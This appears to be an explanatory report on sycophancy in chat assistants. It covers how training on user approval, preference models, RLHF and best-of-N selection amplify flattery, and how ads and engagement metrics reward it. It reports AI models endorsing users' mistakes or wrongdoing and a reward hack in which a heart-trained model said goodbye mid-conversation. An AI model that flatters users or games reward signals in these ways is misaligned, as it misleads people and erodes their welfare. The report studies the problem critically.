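# Engagement-optimised AI and the conflict between what users prefer and what serves them

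## How chat assistants are trained, tested and measured

Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Meta AI are computer programs that answer questions and carry out requests in ordinary language. More than a billion people use ChatGPT alone, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Developers revise these assistants often and decide which revisions to keep partly by what users like and how often they come back. A reply that pleases the user usually helps too, but sometimes it does harm, and relying on these measures can then lead a company to keep a revision that serves users worse.

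Suppose a user tells an assistant that they kept a friend waiting for an hour out of spite, and that the friend is now furious. In one reply, the assistant assures the user that the friend deserved it. In another, it points out that the delay was unkind and suggests an apology. The user gives the first reply a thumbs-up.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, had 800 people each discuss a real conflict from their own life with a chat model. Some participants got a model that endorsed their actions, and the rest got one that did not. The first group rated the model's replies higher, trusted it more and said they were more likely to use it again. They were also about 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise resolve the conflict.

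Sycophancy is an assistant's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user when the facts or the user's interests do not warrant it. Backing a user who is in the right is not sycophantic, so researchers have to decide when agreement is warranted, which is the hard part. Cheng and colleagues tested eleven AI models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, using only posts on which the forum had ruled against the writer. On average, the models endorsed the writer's conduct in 51% of these cases. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) instead lists agreement with false statements, support for a user's existing politics, and failure to question how a user frames a situation. Sycophancy rates from different studies therefore cannot be compared without checking what each study counted.

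### The product cycle

A chat assistant starts as a large language model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) describes the model as a function that takes in a string of words and gives a probability for every word that might come next. Strictly, it works on tokens, chunks of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. In **pre-training**, engineers adjust the weights until the model predicts the next word well across an enormous body of text. The resulting model can continue a passage but is of little use as an assistant, because the most likely continuation of a question may not be a good answer to it.

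Later stages of training turn this predictor into a product. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the company's procedure as of that spring. In **fine-tuning**, the company trains the model on a broad set of ideal responses, some written by people and some by earlier models, so that it learns the form and manner of a good answer.

The next stage is **reinforcement learning**. The company gives the model a prompt, has it write several responses, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Each source of scores is called a reward signal. OpenAI combines several, which cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for model behaviour, and whether users like it. Changing how much each signal counts also changes how the final model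 behaves.

People cannot score every response by hand. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) describes a common solution, which is to train a second model, called a preference model, on human choices so that it can predict which response people will prefer. Its predictions then serve as a reward signal. Companies now also train on synthetic data that they generate from written principles, though human feedback remains central. Most preference data records what someone liked at the moment of reading.

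Any scoring system can lead to reward hacking, meaning behaviour that raises the score without delivering what the score was meant to measure. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) describe training a model at Meta partly on the heart reactions that users leave on replies. Users often leave a heart when they end a pleasant chat, and the version trained most strongly on these reactions began to say goodbye in the middle of conversations.

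Before release, a model goes through **offline tests**, which involve no live users. OpenAI runs the candidate model through sets of problems in mathematics, coding and conversation, and treats the results as "a proxy for how useful our model is for our users". A proxy is something measured in place of what one cares about. Staff also talk with the model in sessions the company calls "vibe checks". Separate safety evaluations could block a launch, but in 2025 they dealt mostly with malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

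A candidate that passes goes into an **A/B test**, a trial in which the company randomly gives users different versions of the product and compares their behaviour. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Larger tests can detect smaller differences. In the Meta trial, Han and colleagues randomly assigned users to one of three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts. Users leave a heart on roughly one reply in a thousand, so a million prompts bring in about 1,000 hearts, and chance alone makes the gap between two versions vary by about 46 hearts (one standard error). The milder of the two retrained versions drew about 97 more hearts than the original, a difference of slightly over two standard errors, which is statistically significant by the usual test. The calculation treats every prompt as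 independent, but one user may leave several hearts, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

Trials of this size are easy for a big company to run. Chatterji and colleagues counted about 2.6 billion ChatGPT messages a day in June 2025, and three million prompts is roughly a thousandth of one day's total. A company with so much traffic can quickly detect very small changes in how much people like its product.

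After release, the cycle starts again with new ratings and conversations from users. In the year after it launched GPT-4o, OpenAI shipped five major updates to the model, including one in April 2025 that it withdrew within days because the model flattered users excessively. When users of Anthropic's Claude press the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button, they also share the conversation with the company, as Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) explains. Anthropic's researchers use such conversations to test later models. Meta built its heart-prediction model from a million examples of live traffic.

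### Approval, engagement and welfare

*Approval* is a user's immediate favourable reaction to a response, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or a high rating. It is simple to collect, but few users give it. At Meta, hearts were also concentrated in certain kinds of conversation, including emotional bonding with the assistant and help with personal writing, so a model trained on hearts learns mainly from those conversations.

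*Engagement* is how much people use a product, measured by messages sent, time spent, or days on which they return. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) counts a person as active if they sent a message in the past seven days, and reports that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. A related measure, *retention*, is the share of users still active after a set period. Han and colleagues counted a newcomer to Meta AI as retained if they were active 8 to 14 days after their first day.

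*Welfare* is how well a person's life goes, judged by their own considered view rather than by what they pick in the moment. For the user with the furious friend, it would depend on things like whether the friendship survived and what the user thought of the advice a few months later.

| Quantity | A possible measure | When the company can have it |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | Thumbs-up or heart on a reply | At once |
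| Engagement | Messages sent, days active in a week | Within days |
| Retention | Still active on days 8 to 14 | After about two weeks |
| Welfare | The user's own later verdict on the advice and its results | After weeks or months, and only if someone asks |

Approval and retention are loosely correlated. In Meta's data, a rise of ten percentage points in a user's rate of hearts on the first day went with 8% higher odds of retention. If the retention rate were otherwise 50%, that would make it about 52%. This doesn't show that approval causes retention, because people who were going to stay anyway may give more hearts.

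It is harder to tell how engagement relates to welfare. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, since the user got what they came for and left. The company does track whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, because it reasons that people come back to what is useful. That reasoning is sound for someone who wants lab results explained, but weaker for someone who wants advice about a quarrel and may come back because the last reply was pleasant to read.

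Server logs do not measure users' welfare. Anthropic acknowledges that chat transcripts do not show how people acted on Claude's guidance, or whom they would have asked instead, and proposes interviewing users later. Such interviews are feasible but slow, and they reach far fewer people than a feedback button under every reply.

### The argument in four premises

The case that the incentive runs the wrong way rests on four claims.

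1. Users favour agreeable responses.
2. Companies train on, or select for, what users favour.
3. Some of those agreeable responses harm the users who receive them.
4. The harm shows up late or never in the company's figures.

If all four hold, a version of the assistant with more of the harmful trait will tend to do better in the company's tests than a version with less, even if nobody at the company intends this or notices it. Cheng and colleagues conclude that "the very feature that causes harm also drives engagement." Their data support a slightly weaker claim, because they asked participants whether they would return but did not observe whether they did.

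There is decent evidence that users prefer agreement, at least in personal conflicts. Across experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants rated replies that sided with them 9 to 15% higher in quality. Meta has said it trained on users' heart reactions, and OpenAI has said it added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its April 2025 update. Both companies also say they run candidate models through A/B tests that count user approval.

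The evidence of harm is less direct. Cheng and colleagues measured what people intended to do straight after reading a reply or finishing a single conversation, and an unwillingness to apologise is only a probable sign that someone will end up worse off. They also compared replies that endorsed the user with replies that disapproved, without a neutral condition, so their experiments don't show how sycophantic advice compares with no advice at all. Sharma and colleagues came closer to measuring welfare itself by using automated classifiers to examine 1.5 million Claude conversations. Some users had sent partners or relatives messages that Claude drafted, then returned with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition". Users visibly acted against their own values in about 0.018% of conversations, or one in 5,500. The researchers consider this a lower bound, since a user who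 regrets a message may never return to the chat to mention it.

Whether ordinary tests catch the harm done by flattering advice depends mostly on when users notice it. If they noticed at once, they would press thumbs-down or leave, and the tests would catch the problem. Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Conversations with a marked potential to distort a user's beliefs, judgements or actions got thumbs-up more often than average. Approval was well below average where there were signs that users had actually acted against their own values, often with regret. It was above average where users had actually taken on a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. This pattern fits the argument that ratings register only the harm people recognise during the conversation, but it does not prove it, because the ratings come from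 volunteers and apply to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same people would have rated a franker reply.

Other harms may build up too gradually for anyone to connect them with a particular reply. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports one such harm in its title. A person who slowly comes to find friends tiresome has no reason to give the chatbot a thumbs-down, and may well use it more.

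Companies can act against their incentives. Anthropic trained its model Opus 4.7 on invented relationship dilemmas to reduce sycophancy, and measured half the previous version's rate of sycophancy in relationship guidance.

### Which uses the argument covers

The argument concerns some responses, mostly in personal advice and emotional conversations, which are a small part of how people use general-purpose assistants. Chatterji and colleagues classified about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages from May 2024 to June 2025 and found that 1.9% were about relationships and personal reflection and another 0.4% were about games and role play. Practical guidance, writing and seeking information together made up more than three-quarters of messages, and OpenAI reports that these were still the three most common uses in 2026.

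The share is larger under a broader definition. Anthropic counted every conversation in which someone asked what they personally should do, including questions about health, careers and money, and found that these made up about 6% of Claude conversations. Its classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of them, or roughly one in two hundred of all conversations. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships. Sharma and colleagues similarly found a marked potential for distortion in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those on software development, which accounted for about 40% of use.

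When users ask for help with code, their ratings stay fairly close to what serves them, because they can run the code. If it fails, they give it a thumbs-down within minutes, however warmly the assistant praised it. They can't test advice about a marriage this way, so their ratings are a weaker guide to whether it helped them.

Even 1.9% of ChatGPT messages would be about 50 million a day at the volume of June 2025. Figures for ChatGPT and Claude also don't apply to companion chatbots, which companies sell or people use mainly as a friend, partner or confidant. Emotional talk is the main use of these chatbots.

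## Why usage pays the company and can cost the user

A company has more reason to select for what users favour if extra use earns it money, which depends on how it charges. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta earn or plan to earn money from their assistants in four main ways: flat subscriptions, advertising, payment by use, and commissions on sales.

### What each way of charging rewards

Under a flat subscription, a customer who sends ten messages a month pays the same as one who sends ten thousand. Each reply uses computing power that the company pays for, so its most profitable subscribers use the assistant lightly and keep renewing.

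Heavy use can be expensive for the company, as Anthropic found in early 2026 when some subscribers connected Claude to OpenClaw, a program that feeds it tasks automatically, and left it running day and night. *Anthropic刚说免费送Agent额度，结果2小时后就反悔了* (字母榜, 2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, gives an estimate of more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw running at the time. Anthropic blocked such programs from its subscriptions, citing "outsized strain" on its infrastructure. Usage limits are also at issue in a lawsuit over Claude Max, a subscription that Anthropic advertised as offering "5x or 20x more usage". *Anthropic must face Claude Max ad claims, report says* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a US judge let key claims proceed and dismissed others.

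A subscriber who stops opening the app will probably cancel eventually, so the company still needs people to come back and to like the product enough to renew. They may renew whether or not its advice was good.

With **advertising**, the company earns money when users see ads, and every further message is a chance to show one. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI pitches ChatGPT ads at Cannes as CPM collapses*, reports that the price of a thousand ad views in ChatGPT fell from $60 to $25 within weeks. At the lower price, OpenAI has to show 2.4 times as many ads to earn the same amount.

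Under **pay-per-use**, which is common among businesses and software developers, the customer pays for each request or for the amount of text the model processes. The seller therefore earns more from long exchanges, even when the customer would prefer a short one. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who wants a quick answer from a chatbot that charges per call.

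Business customers limit how far a seller can take this, because they watch their bills and can switch. Rijo (2026), in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*, reports that Anthropic has 11,900 customers spending more than $100,000, and that its newer model Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40% compared with Opus 5. A customer would have to run two-thirds more tasks for Anthropic to earn the same income from them. Anthropic presumably expects the lower cost to bring in more work, or fears losing the customer to a rival. Someone asking for advice about a quarrel gets no such bill, and would find it hard to judge which of two assistants gives better advice.

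A **sales commission** pays the company when the assistant helps a user buy something. Time spent chatting earns the company nothing unless it leads to a purchase. The risk is that the assistant will push users to buy things they don't need.

| Way of charging | What one more message does for the company | What it rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Flat subscription | Adds a computing cost | Renewal, preferably with light use |
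| Advertising | Adds a cost, and may add an ad view | Frequent and long use |
| Pay-per-use | Adds a payment | More and longer tasks, while the customer thinks them worth the bill |
| Sales commission | Adds a cost, and may lead to a sale | Purchases through the assistant |

### How the companies earn money in late 2026

OpenAI makes money from subscriptions, advertising and pay-per-use. It announced in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (January 2026) that it would test ads in the free version of ChatGPT and in Go, a subscription at $8 a month. The more expensive plans have no ads. Microsoft had already put ads in its Copilot assistant, as Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* points out.

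OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) reports that less than 200 days after launch, the ad programme was earning revenue at a rate of $1 billion a year from tens of thousands of advertisers. In October, EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reported that the programme reached 89 countries.

Ad revenue of $1 billion a year is about $1 for each of ChatGPT's roughly one billion weekly users, while a Go subscriber pays $96 a year. Ads earn more than $1 per person who sees them, because the billion includes subscribers on ad-free plans and others who see no ads. Even so, OpenAI probably gains much more at present from turning a free user into a subscriber than from showing that user a few more ads.

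That could change if advertising grows as much as some people expect. Stan asks whether ChatGPT's ads could bring in $100 billion a year by 2030. At $25 per thousand views, the current $1 billion a year requires about 110 million ad views a day, or one for every 24 messages at June 2025 volume. At the same price and volume, $100 billion would require about four ads per message. OpenAI would need much higher prices, many more ads in each conversation, or many more conversations. Needing more conversations would give it a strong reason to prolong use.

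During its ad test, OpenAI let free users turn ads off if they accepted fewer free messages a day. Without ads, a free user's messages only cost the company money, and it limits them. Ad revenue helps cover the cost of some of those messages.

*OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) describes how ChatGPT chooses ads. A language model infers what the user wants from several turns of the conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. A longer conversation may offer more places for ads. It may also be worth more to advertisers because it should reveal more about what the user might buy.

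OpenAI promises that ads will not influence answers and that it will label them and keep them separate from the reply. "We do not optimize for time spent in ChatGPT," it writes, and it says it puts users' trust and experience ahead of revenue. For the test, it ruled out ads for users it believed to be under 18 and ads near sensitive subjects such as health, mental health and politics. These exclusions keep ads out of some of the conversations where flattery is most dangerous. They do not remove the incentive entirely, because a user who gets into the habit of confiding in ChatGPT may also ask it for recipes and travel tips, where ads can appear.

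Claude has no advertising. Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* says the company earns its money from enterprise contracts and paid subscriptions, and promises to explain its reasons openly if it ever has to revisit its decision not to run ads. In November 2026, Programmatic Spain's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* reported that Anthropic was still ruling out ads, but that its stock market listing and large financial commitments could test that position.

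Meta earns most of its money from advertising on its social networks, but it plans to charge businesses a fee when Muse, its AI agent that can shop on a user's behalf, helps complete a sale (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse*). *Meta's Muse AI* (Sunny K S) reports that Meta also plans to sell subscriptions, and describes Zuckerberg's aim as helping people get things done and earning from the value created. Zuckerberg expects Muse to bring in more revenue per user than Meta's existing apps (Bell, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta is 'entering a new phase' with Muse*). If commissions become the main source of that revenue, Meta's incentive will shift from keeping people chatting towards keeping them buying.

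### What a return visit shows

OpenAI's argument that people come back to what is useful is also a commercial one. OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that if ChatGPT really helps someone, that person will want it to do more and will "decide to subscribe for the long haul". The company added that it was working on better measures of long-term usefulness after an update earlier that year had made ChatGPT flatter users.

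The argument has some force. Subscribers can cancel every month, and people do not usually keep paying for a tool that fails them.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that ads would give a company a reason to increase how long people spend with an assistant and "how often they return", even if the ads were kept separate from the replies. Neither, it says, necessarily goes with being helpful. Like OpenAI, it notes that the most useful conversation may be a short one. In Anthropic's example, a user mentions sleeping badly. An assistant without ads would look into stress, habits and surroundings, while one that depends on ads would also have to consider whether there is something to sell.

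Anthropic is also a competitor with something to gain. Forrester describes its Super Bowl campaign, which had the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude." The argument about return visits also applies to Anthropic's subscriptions, though less strongly, since they depend on people wanting to come back. Enterprise contracts are less affected because the employer who pays usually cares about the work done and has little interest in whether staff enjoy the conversation.

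Other critics doubt that outsiders could tell if OpenAI broke its promises. NYU Stern's *OpenAI's New Business Model* argues that labelling ads is not enough, because users cannot check whether the company has subtly biased the chatbot's answers without access to the training data or fine-tuning process. It also questions whether a chatbot can reliably recognise sensitive topics among billions of personal questions.

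OpenAI has a partial answer to the first objection. EconoTimes reports that the system that picks ads runs separately from the one that writes replies. This makes it harder for an individual advertiser to influence a reply. But a company that earns money from ads could still train or release a model that people use more, without any advertiser's involvement. Some critics also see a precedent in Facebook. Fidji Simo, who wrote OpenAI's January announcement, earlier led the launch of ads in Facebook's news feed, according to Digiday. Anthropic says that advertising's influence has tended to grow over time in ad-funded products.

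Return visits may not show that a product is useful. Even a company that had no ads and cared only about its users could misread them.

### A user with two selves

In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) analyse this case mathematically. They assume a platform whose only goal is to make its users better off. The platform can measure how long people stay but not what they get out of it, so it treats longer sessions as a sign of happier users. Kleinberg and his colleagues had feeds of posts and videos in mind, but their reasoning partly applies to chat assistants.

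They start with a party where a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips. The host refills it, concluding that the guest loves chips, but the guest may be hoping that someone will take it away. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right.

The model splits the user into two selves. The long-run self thinks ahead, and its preferences count in the model as what the person really wants. The impulsive self reacts only to the item in front of it.

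1. The long-run self estimates whether a visit will be worthwhile on average, including any time it expects to lose to impulse. If not, the user stays away.
2. The user looks at an item. While the long-run self is still interested, each item gives it an average value *v*. Each item also costs *W*, the value of whatever else the user could have been doing.
3. After each item, the long-run self remains interested with probability *q*. Otherwise it has had enough, and further items are worth nothing to it.
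4. With probability *p*, the item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user moves on to the next one without thinking. If it does not, the long-run self decides, and leaves if it has had enough.

The content's "moreishness", *p*, is named after food that makes people want another bite. Its "span", *q*, is how long the user's real interest lasts.

A session therefore has two phases. In the first, the user is getting something out of it. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item gives a net value of *v* − *W*. In the second, the long-run self has had enough but impulse keeps the user there for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, each of which costs *W*. Adding the two phases gives

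Expected items = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Expected value to the user = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

The second formula holds unless its result is negative, in which case the user stays away and both figures are zero.

Raising either *p* or *q* makes sessions longer. Raising *p* leaves the user worse off, while raising *q* benefits the user, provided items are worth more than the alternative. The table below puts invented numbers into the formulas, with *v* = 3 and *W* = 1 throughout.

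| Version | *q* | *p* | Expected items | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| Holds real interest longer | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| More moreish | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| As moreish as users will bear | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

The second and third versions both raise the average session from two items to five. An A/B test that measured session length would give them the same score, although one more than doubles the value of a visit and the other cuts it by three-quarters. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that even someone who wrote a browser add-on to reorder a feed for the user's benefit would end up favouring whatever held attention, if they had only the user's past behaviour to go on.

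The last row shows that if the platform can change only *p*, sessions are longest at the setting where the user gets nothing from visiting. Any further increase makes the user quit. Engagement would climb steadily and then suddenly drop to zero, which the authors compare to going "cold turkey". They suggest that this may be why some of the heaviest users of social media announce that they are deleting their accounts.

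Some moreishness can benefit the user. In a variant of the model, content becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, as often happens with things people enjoy. If the value of each item in the original version rises from 3 towards 4 as *p* rises from 0 towards 1, the user is best off at a *p* of about 0.29, slightly better than with no moreishness. Sessions keep getting longer until *p* reaches about 0.85, where the user's gain has again fallen to zero. A warm tone in a chat assistant may work like this. Some warmth can make advice easier to take in, but too much can keep people talking after the conversation has stopped helping.

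"The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want" proves that when the most engaging content differs from the most valuable, the engaging content is more moreish (it creates a stronger impulse to keep consuming), or it holds the user's interest longer while giving less value per item, or both. The paper's example of the second is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have been enough. A chat assistant could do much the same by answering half of a question so that the user has to ask for the rest. Even a perfectly disciplined user would keep going in such cases until the job was done.

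If no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value, a platform that maximises engagement will give users close to the best result available. How much a company can rely on usage figures therefore depends on what people are using the product for.

The model fits chat assistants poorly, partly because a chat user normally has to type the next message, while a feed can carry on by itself. Having to type gives the user's long-run self a chance to intervene. Kleinberg and colleagues study a related case in which users must choose each item from a set of suggestions. Having to choose interrupts the impulse, though an attractive suggestion can trigger it again.

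The more important difference here is that the long-run self in the model can accurately predict how much it will gain from a visit, so users never knowingly return to something that leaves them worse off overall. They may lose much of the benefit, but they quit before it turns negative. Someone who has received flattering advice from an assistant may not know that it was bad, so they can overestimate what they gain from the assistant and keep returning after it has begun to do them more harm than good.

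### An invented example

A simpler calculation shows what can happen when users keep returning to something that harms them. The numbers are invented.

Suppose that after every conversation a user returns for another with the same probability *r*, and otherwise leaves for good. The expected number of conversations, including the first, is 1 + *r* + *r*² + … = 1/(1 − *r*). If each conversation changes the user's welfare by an average of *v*, after subtracting the value of what else the user could have done with the time, the expected total change is *v*/(1 − *r*).

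A company tests two versions of its assistant. With the candid version, users return after half of their conversations (*r* = 0.5), and each conversation is worth 2 to the user (*v* = 2). The average user has 2 conversations and gains 4. With the agreeable version, users return after 80% of their conversations (*r* = 0.8), but each conversation does slight harm (*v* = −0.5). The average user has 5 conversations and loses 2.5.

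The agreeable version does much better on retention and number of conversations. A company that sells ads could show them in two and a half times as many conversations. One that charges a flat fee would spend more on computing but keep its subscribers longer. Neither company would see the loss of 2.5 in its usage data.

More use is not in itself harmful. If each conversation with the agreeable version were worth 1, the average user would gain 5 from 5 conversations, compared with 4 from the candid version. The two versions would be equally good for the user if each agreeable conversation were worth 0.8, since five times 0.8 is 4. Between 0 and 0.8, users gain something from the agreeable version but less than they would have from the candid one. Even a company that asks users whether they are better off could find this shortfall hard to notice, because they would truthfully say yes.

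Real users' probability of returning varies, and so does the value of advice from one conversation to the next. Some users of the candid version might also leave because it solved their problem, in which case a low *r* would be a sign of success. The example shows only that a company has to know something about *v* and cannot learn it from *r*.

### Users who steer the algorithm

Users can try to influence what an app offers them. Someone who notices that it keeps offering junk can ignore the junk and hope that the app learns. Shirali works out when this is worthwhile.

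In this model, an algorithm repeatedly offers a user content and records the response. The user's long-run self decides whether to engage, and the impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm is designed to maximise total engagement, and after every response it updates its estimate of what kind of user this is. In the main case, it can offer two kinds of content. One is tempting and holds everyone's attention longer. Some users find the other kind more rewarding, while the rest really do prefer the tempting kind.

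One of Shirali's examples is a therapy chatbot with an affirming mode, which can prolong conversations by validating the user's feelings, even if this delays progress. The user decides whether to start a conversation in that mode but has less control over how long it lasts.

If users who would be better served by challenging conversations always accept affirming ones, an algorithm that maximises engagement will keep offering the affirming ones. To change its behaviour, users have to refuse them often enough that they bring in less engagement overall than challenging ones would. If an affirming conversation lasted 20 minutes on average and a challenging one lasted 10, users would have to refuse the affirming kind more than half the time. They also lose something each time they refuse, because even the second-best kind of conversation has some value.

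Their chances also depend on other people. If enough users want the challenging kind and would refuse the affirming kind, the algorithm offers them what they want from the start. If there are too few of them, the default follows everyone else, and each has to decide whether refusing is worth the trouble. It is worth it only for users who look far enough ahead. Shirali measures this by a planning horizon, roughly the number of future interactions that a person takes into account, and shows that it must exceed

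*R*/(*R* − *r*)

Here *R* is the reward from the content that serves the user better, and *r* is now the smaller reward from the tempting content. If the rewards are 10 and 5, the user needs to look just over two interactions ahead. If they are 10 and 8, the user needs to look more than five ahead, and if they are 10 and 9.5, more than twenty. Users with a shorter horizon accept the tempting content every time, so their losses keep growing. A far-sighted user loses only a limited amount at the beginning and then gets what they want.

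Small harms are therefore the hardest to correct in this way, because a reply only slightly worse than the best one gives the user little reason to complain. The difference may still add up over hundreds of conversations.

Shirali also finds that it can help to give users a simple button that tells the algorithm they do not want this kind of content. Clicking it takes a little effort and brings no benefit in itself, but it lets users make their wishes known without giving up the content altogether. With rewards of 10 and 8, conversations of 10 and 20 minutes, and a click that reduces the user's reward by 1, the required horizon falls from 5 interactions to 3.5. The reduction is smaller when the button is more troublesome to use.

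A thumbs-down or a standing request for blunt advice could serve this purpose in a chat assistant if the company's system acts on it. OpenAI says that it does not optimise for time spent, so the assumption that the algorithm maximises engagement may not hold for ChatGPT. But Shirali notes that the same analysis applies to a language model that maximises another score, such as human approval.

The model also assumes that users know which content serves them better. Users who believe an assistant's flattery do not know that other content would serve them better, so they have no reason to refuse the flattery or complain about it.

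## How user approval becomes a training reward

Some users believe an assistant's flattery and give the reply a thumbs-up or a heart. One reaction doesn't change the assistant. To train on reactions, a company first has to turn many of them into a way to score any reply, including replies that nobody has rated.

### From choices to scores

Preference models usually learn from pairs. A rater reads two replies to the same prompt, A and B, and picks the better one. The model gives each reply a score, written *r*, and the gap between the two scores predicts the rater's choice:

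P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(*r*(A) − *r*(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + *e*⁻ᶻ), turns any number *z* into a probability between 0 and 1. If two replies have equal scores, each has a 50% chance of being picked. If A scores one point more than B, raters should pick A 73% of the time, and if A scores two points more, 88% of the time.

The scores are more or less arbitrary at first. For every pair in the data, the training program calculates the probability the model gave to the rater's choice, then adjusts the model's weights to raise it. After enough pairs, the model can score replies it has never seen. Only the gaps between scores matter, since adding ten points to every score would leave the predictions the same.

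The formula does not include raters' reasons for their choices. Suppose they pick a reply that agrees with a user's mistake over an equally well-written correction 55% of the time. The preference model learns to score the agreeing reply about 0.2 points higher, whether the raters were misinformed, polite or careless.

Even such a small gap can matter a great deal once a company trains on it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a company trains an assistant to earn higher scores while limiting how far it drifts from the original model. In the ideal case, training multiplies the probability of each reply by *e* to the power β*r*, then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Here *r* is the reply's score and β is how hard the company pushes for higher scores.

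Suppose an assistant originally agrees with a user's mistake half the time, and agreement scores 0.2 points higher than correction. With β at 1, the trained assistant agrees 55% of the time, the same rate at which raters preferred agreement. With β at 5 it agrees 73% of the time, and with β at 10, 88%, so a slight preference among raters becomes a strong tendency in the assistant. This amplification can also help the user. If raters had preferred corrections by 55 to 45, training with β at 10 would have cut agreement to 12%.

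The effect also depends on the original model. If it almost never agrees with a particular mistake, training has very little agreement to amplify.

### Best-of-N selection

A company can also use a preference model without retraining the assistant. In best-of-N selection, the assistant writes N replies to a prompt, the preference model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one.

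Suppose one in ten of an assistant's replies is flattering and the preference model always scores flattery highest. If the assistant generates one reply, the user sees flattery 10% of the time. If it generates several and the user sees only the highest-scoring one, the figure rises to 34% with four candidates and 81% with sixteen, although the assistant has not changed. Companies also use this method to produce training data. They keep the highest-scoring replies and train the assistant to imitate them.

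### How often scores favour the wrong answer

Early evidence that raters favour agreement came from Anthropic. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024) examined 15,000 pairs of replies from a dataset that the company had used to train the preference model for Claude 2, its 2023 assistant. The researchers had GPT-4 compare the replies in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness, friendliness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each feature raised the chance that a rater would choose a reply. Agreement with the user was consistently among the strongest predictors, but its influence was modest, since no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful replies.

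The same researchers then collected 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space, and compared answers that endorsed them with answers that corrected them. Claude 2's preference model scored a convincing sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. The bare corrections only told the user that the claim seemed wrong, so the model may have been rewarding the presence of an explanation rather than agreement with the user. Corrections that also explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

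Similarly, crowdworkers who could not look anything up generally chose the truthful explanation over the sycophantic one, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each sycophantic answer as the best of 4,096 attempts.

Best-of-N selection with Claude 2's preference model reduced some kinds of sycophancy, but during reinforcement learning Claude 2 became more likely to praise work the user liked and to repeat the user's mistakes. It was already somewhat sycophantic before that stage, so human approval cannot be the only cause. Preference models have changed since 2023, but in their 2026 study of Claude conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that a preference model built to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies still sometimes favoured replies that could distort a user's judgement.

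Shapira's team explains why results vary. They took factual questions and either added a mistaken guess from the user or had the user challenge a correct answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available preference models. The agreeing replies scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. Best-of-N selection made the assistant more sycophantic on those prompts and less sycophantic on the rest. Training on human preferences can therefore make an assistant more honest on most questions but more sycophantic on a large minority.

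Shapira and colleagues also suspect that the bias is stronger when people rate replies to their own prompts, because someone with a mistaken belief will tend to like a reply that agrees with it. They have not tested this. If they are right, thumbs and hearts from users are riskier training data than the judgements of paid raters, who mostly read other people's conversations.

### Meta's training on hearts

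Meta has published the most detailed account of training a widely used assistant on its users' reactions. In it, Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. The team therefore set out to reward what users themselves liked. OpenAI also used thumbs ratings from users in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o.

To choose a reaction, Meta's team first compared how well hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down predicted retention, after adjusting for factors such as how many prompts a newcomer sent on the first day. A ten-percentage-point increase in the share of replies that received a heart was associated with 1.08 times the odds of retention, compared with 1.05 times for thumbs-up and 0.93 times for thumbs-down. For a newcomer who received ten replies, that increase equals one more reaction. Thumbs-down predicted leaving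 about as strongly as hearts predicted staying, but Meta chose hearts, which users also tended to give to encouraging replies.

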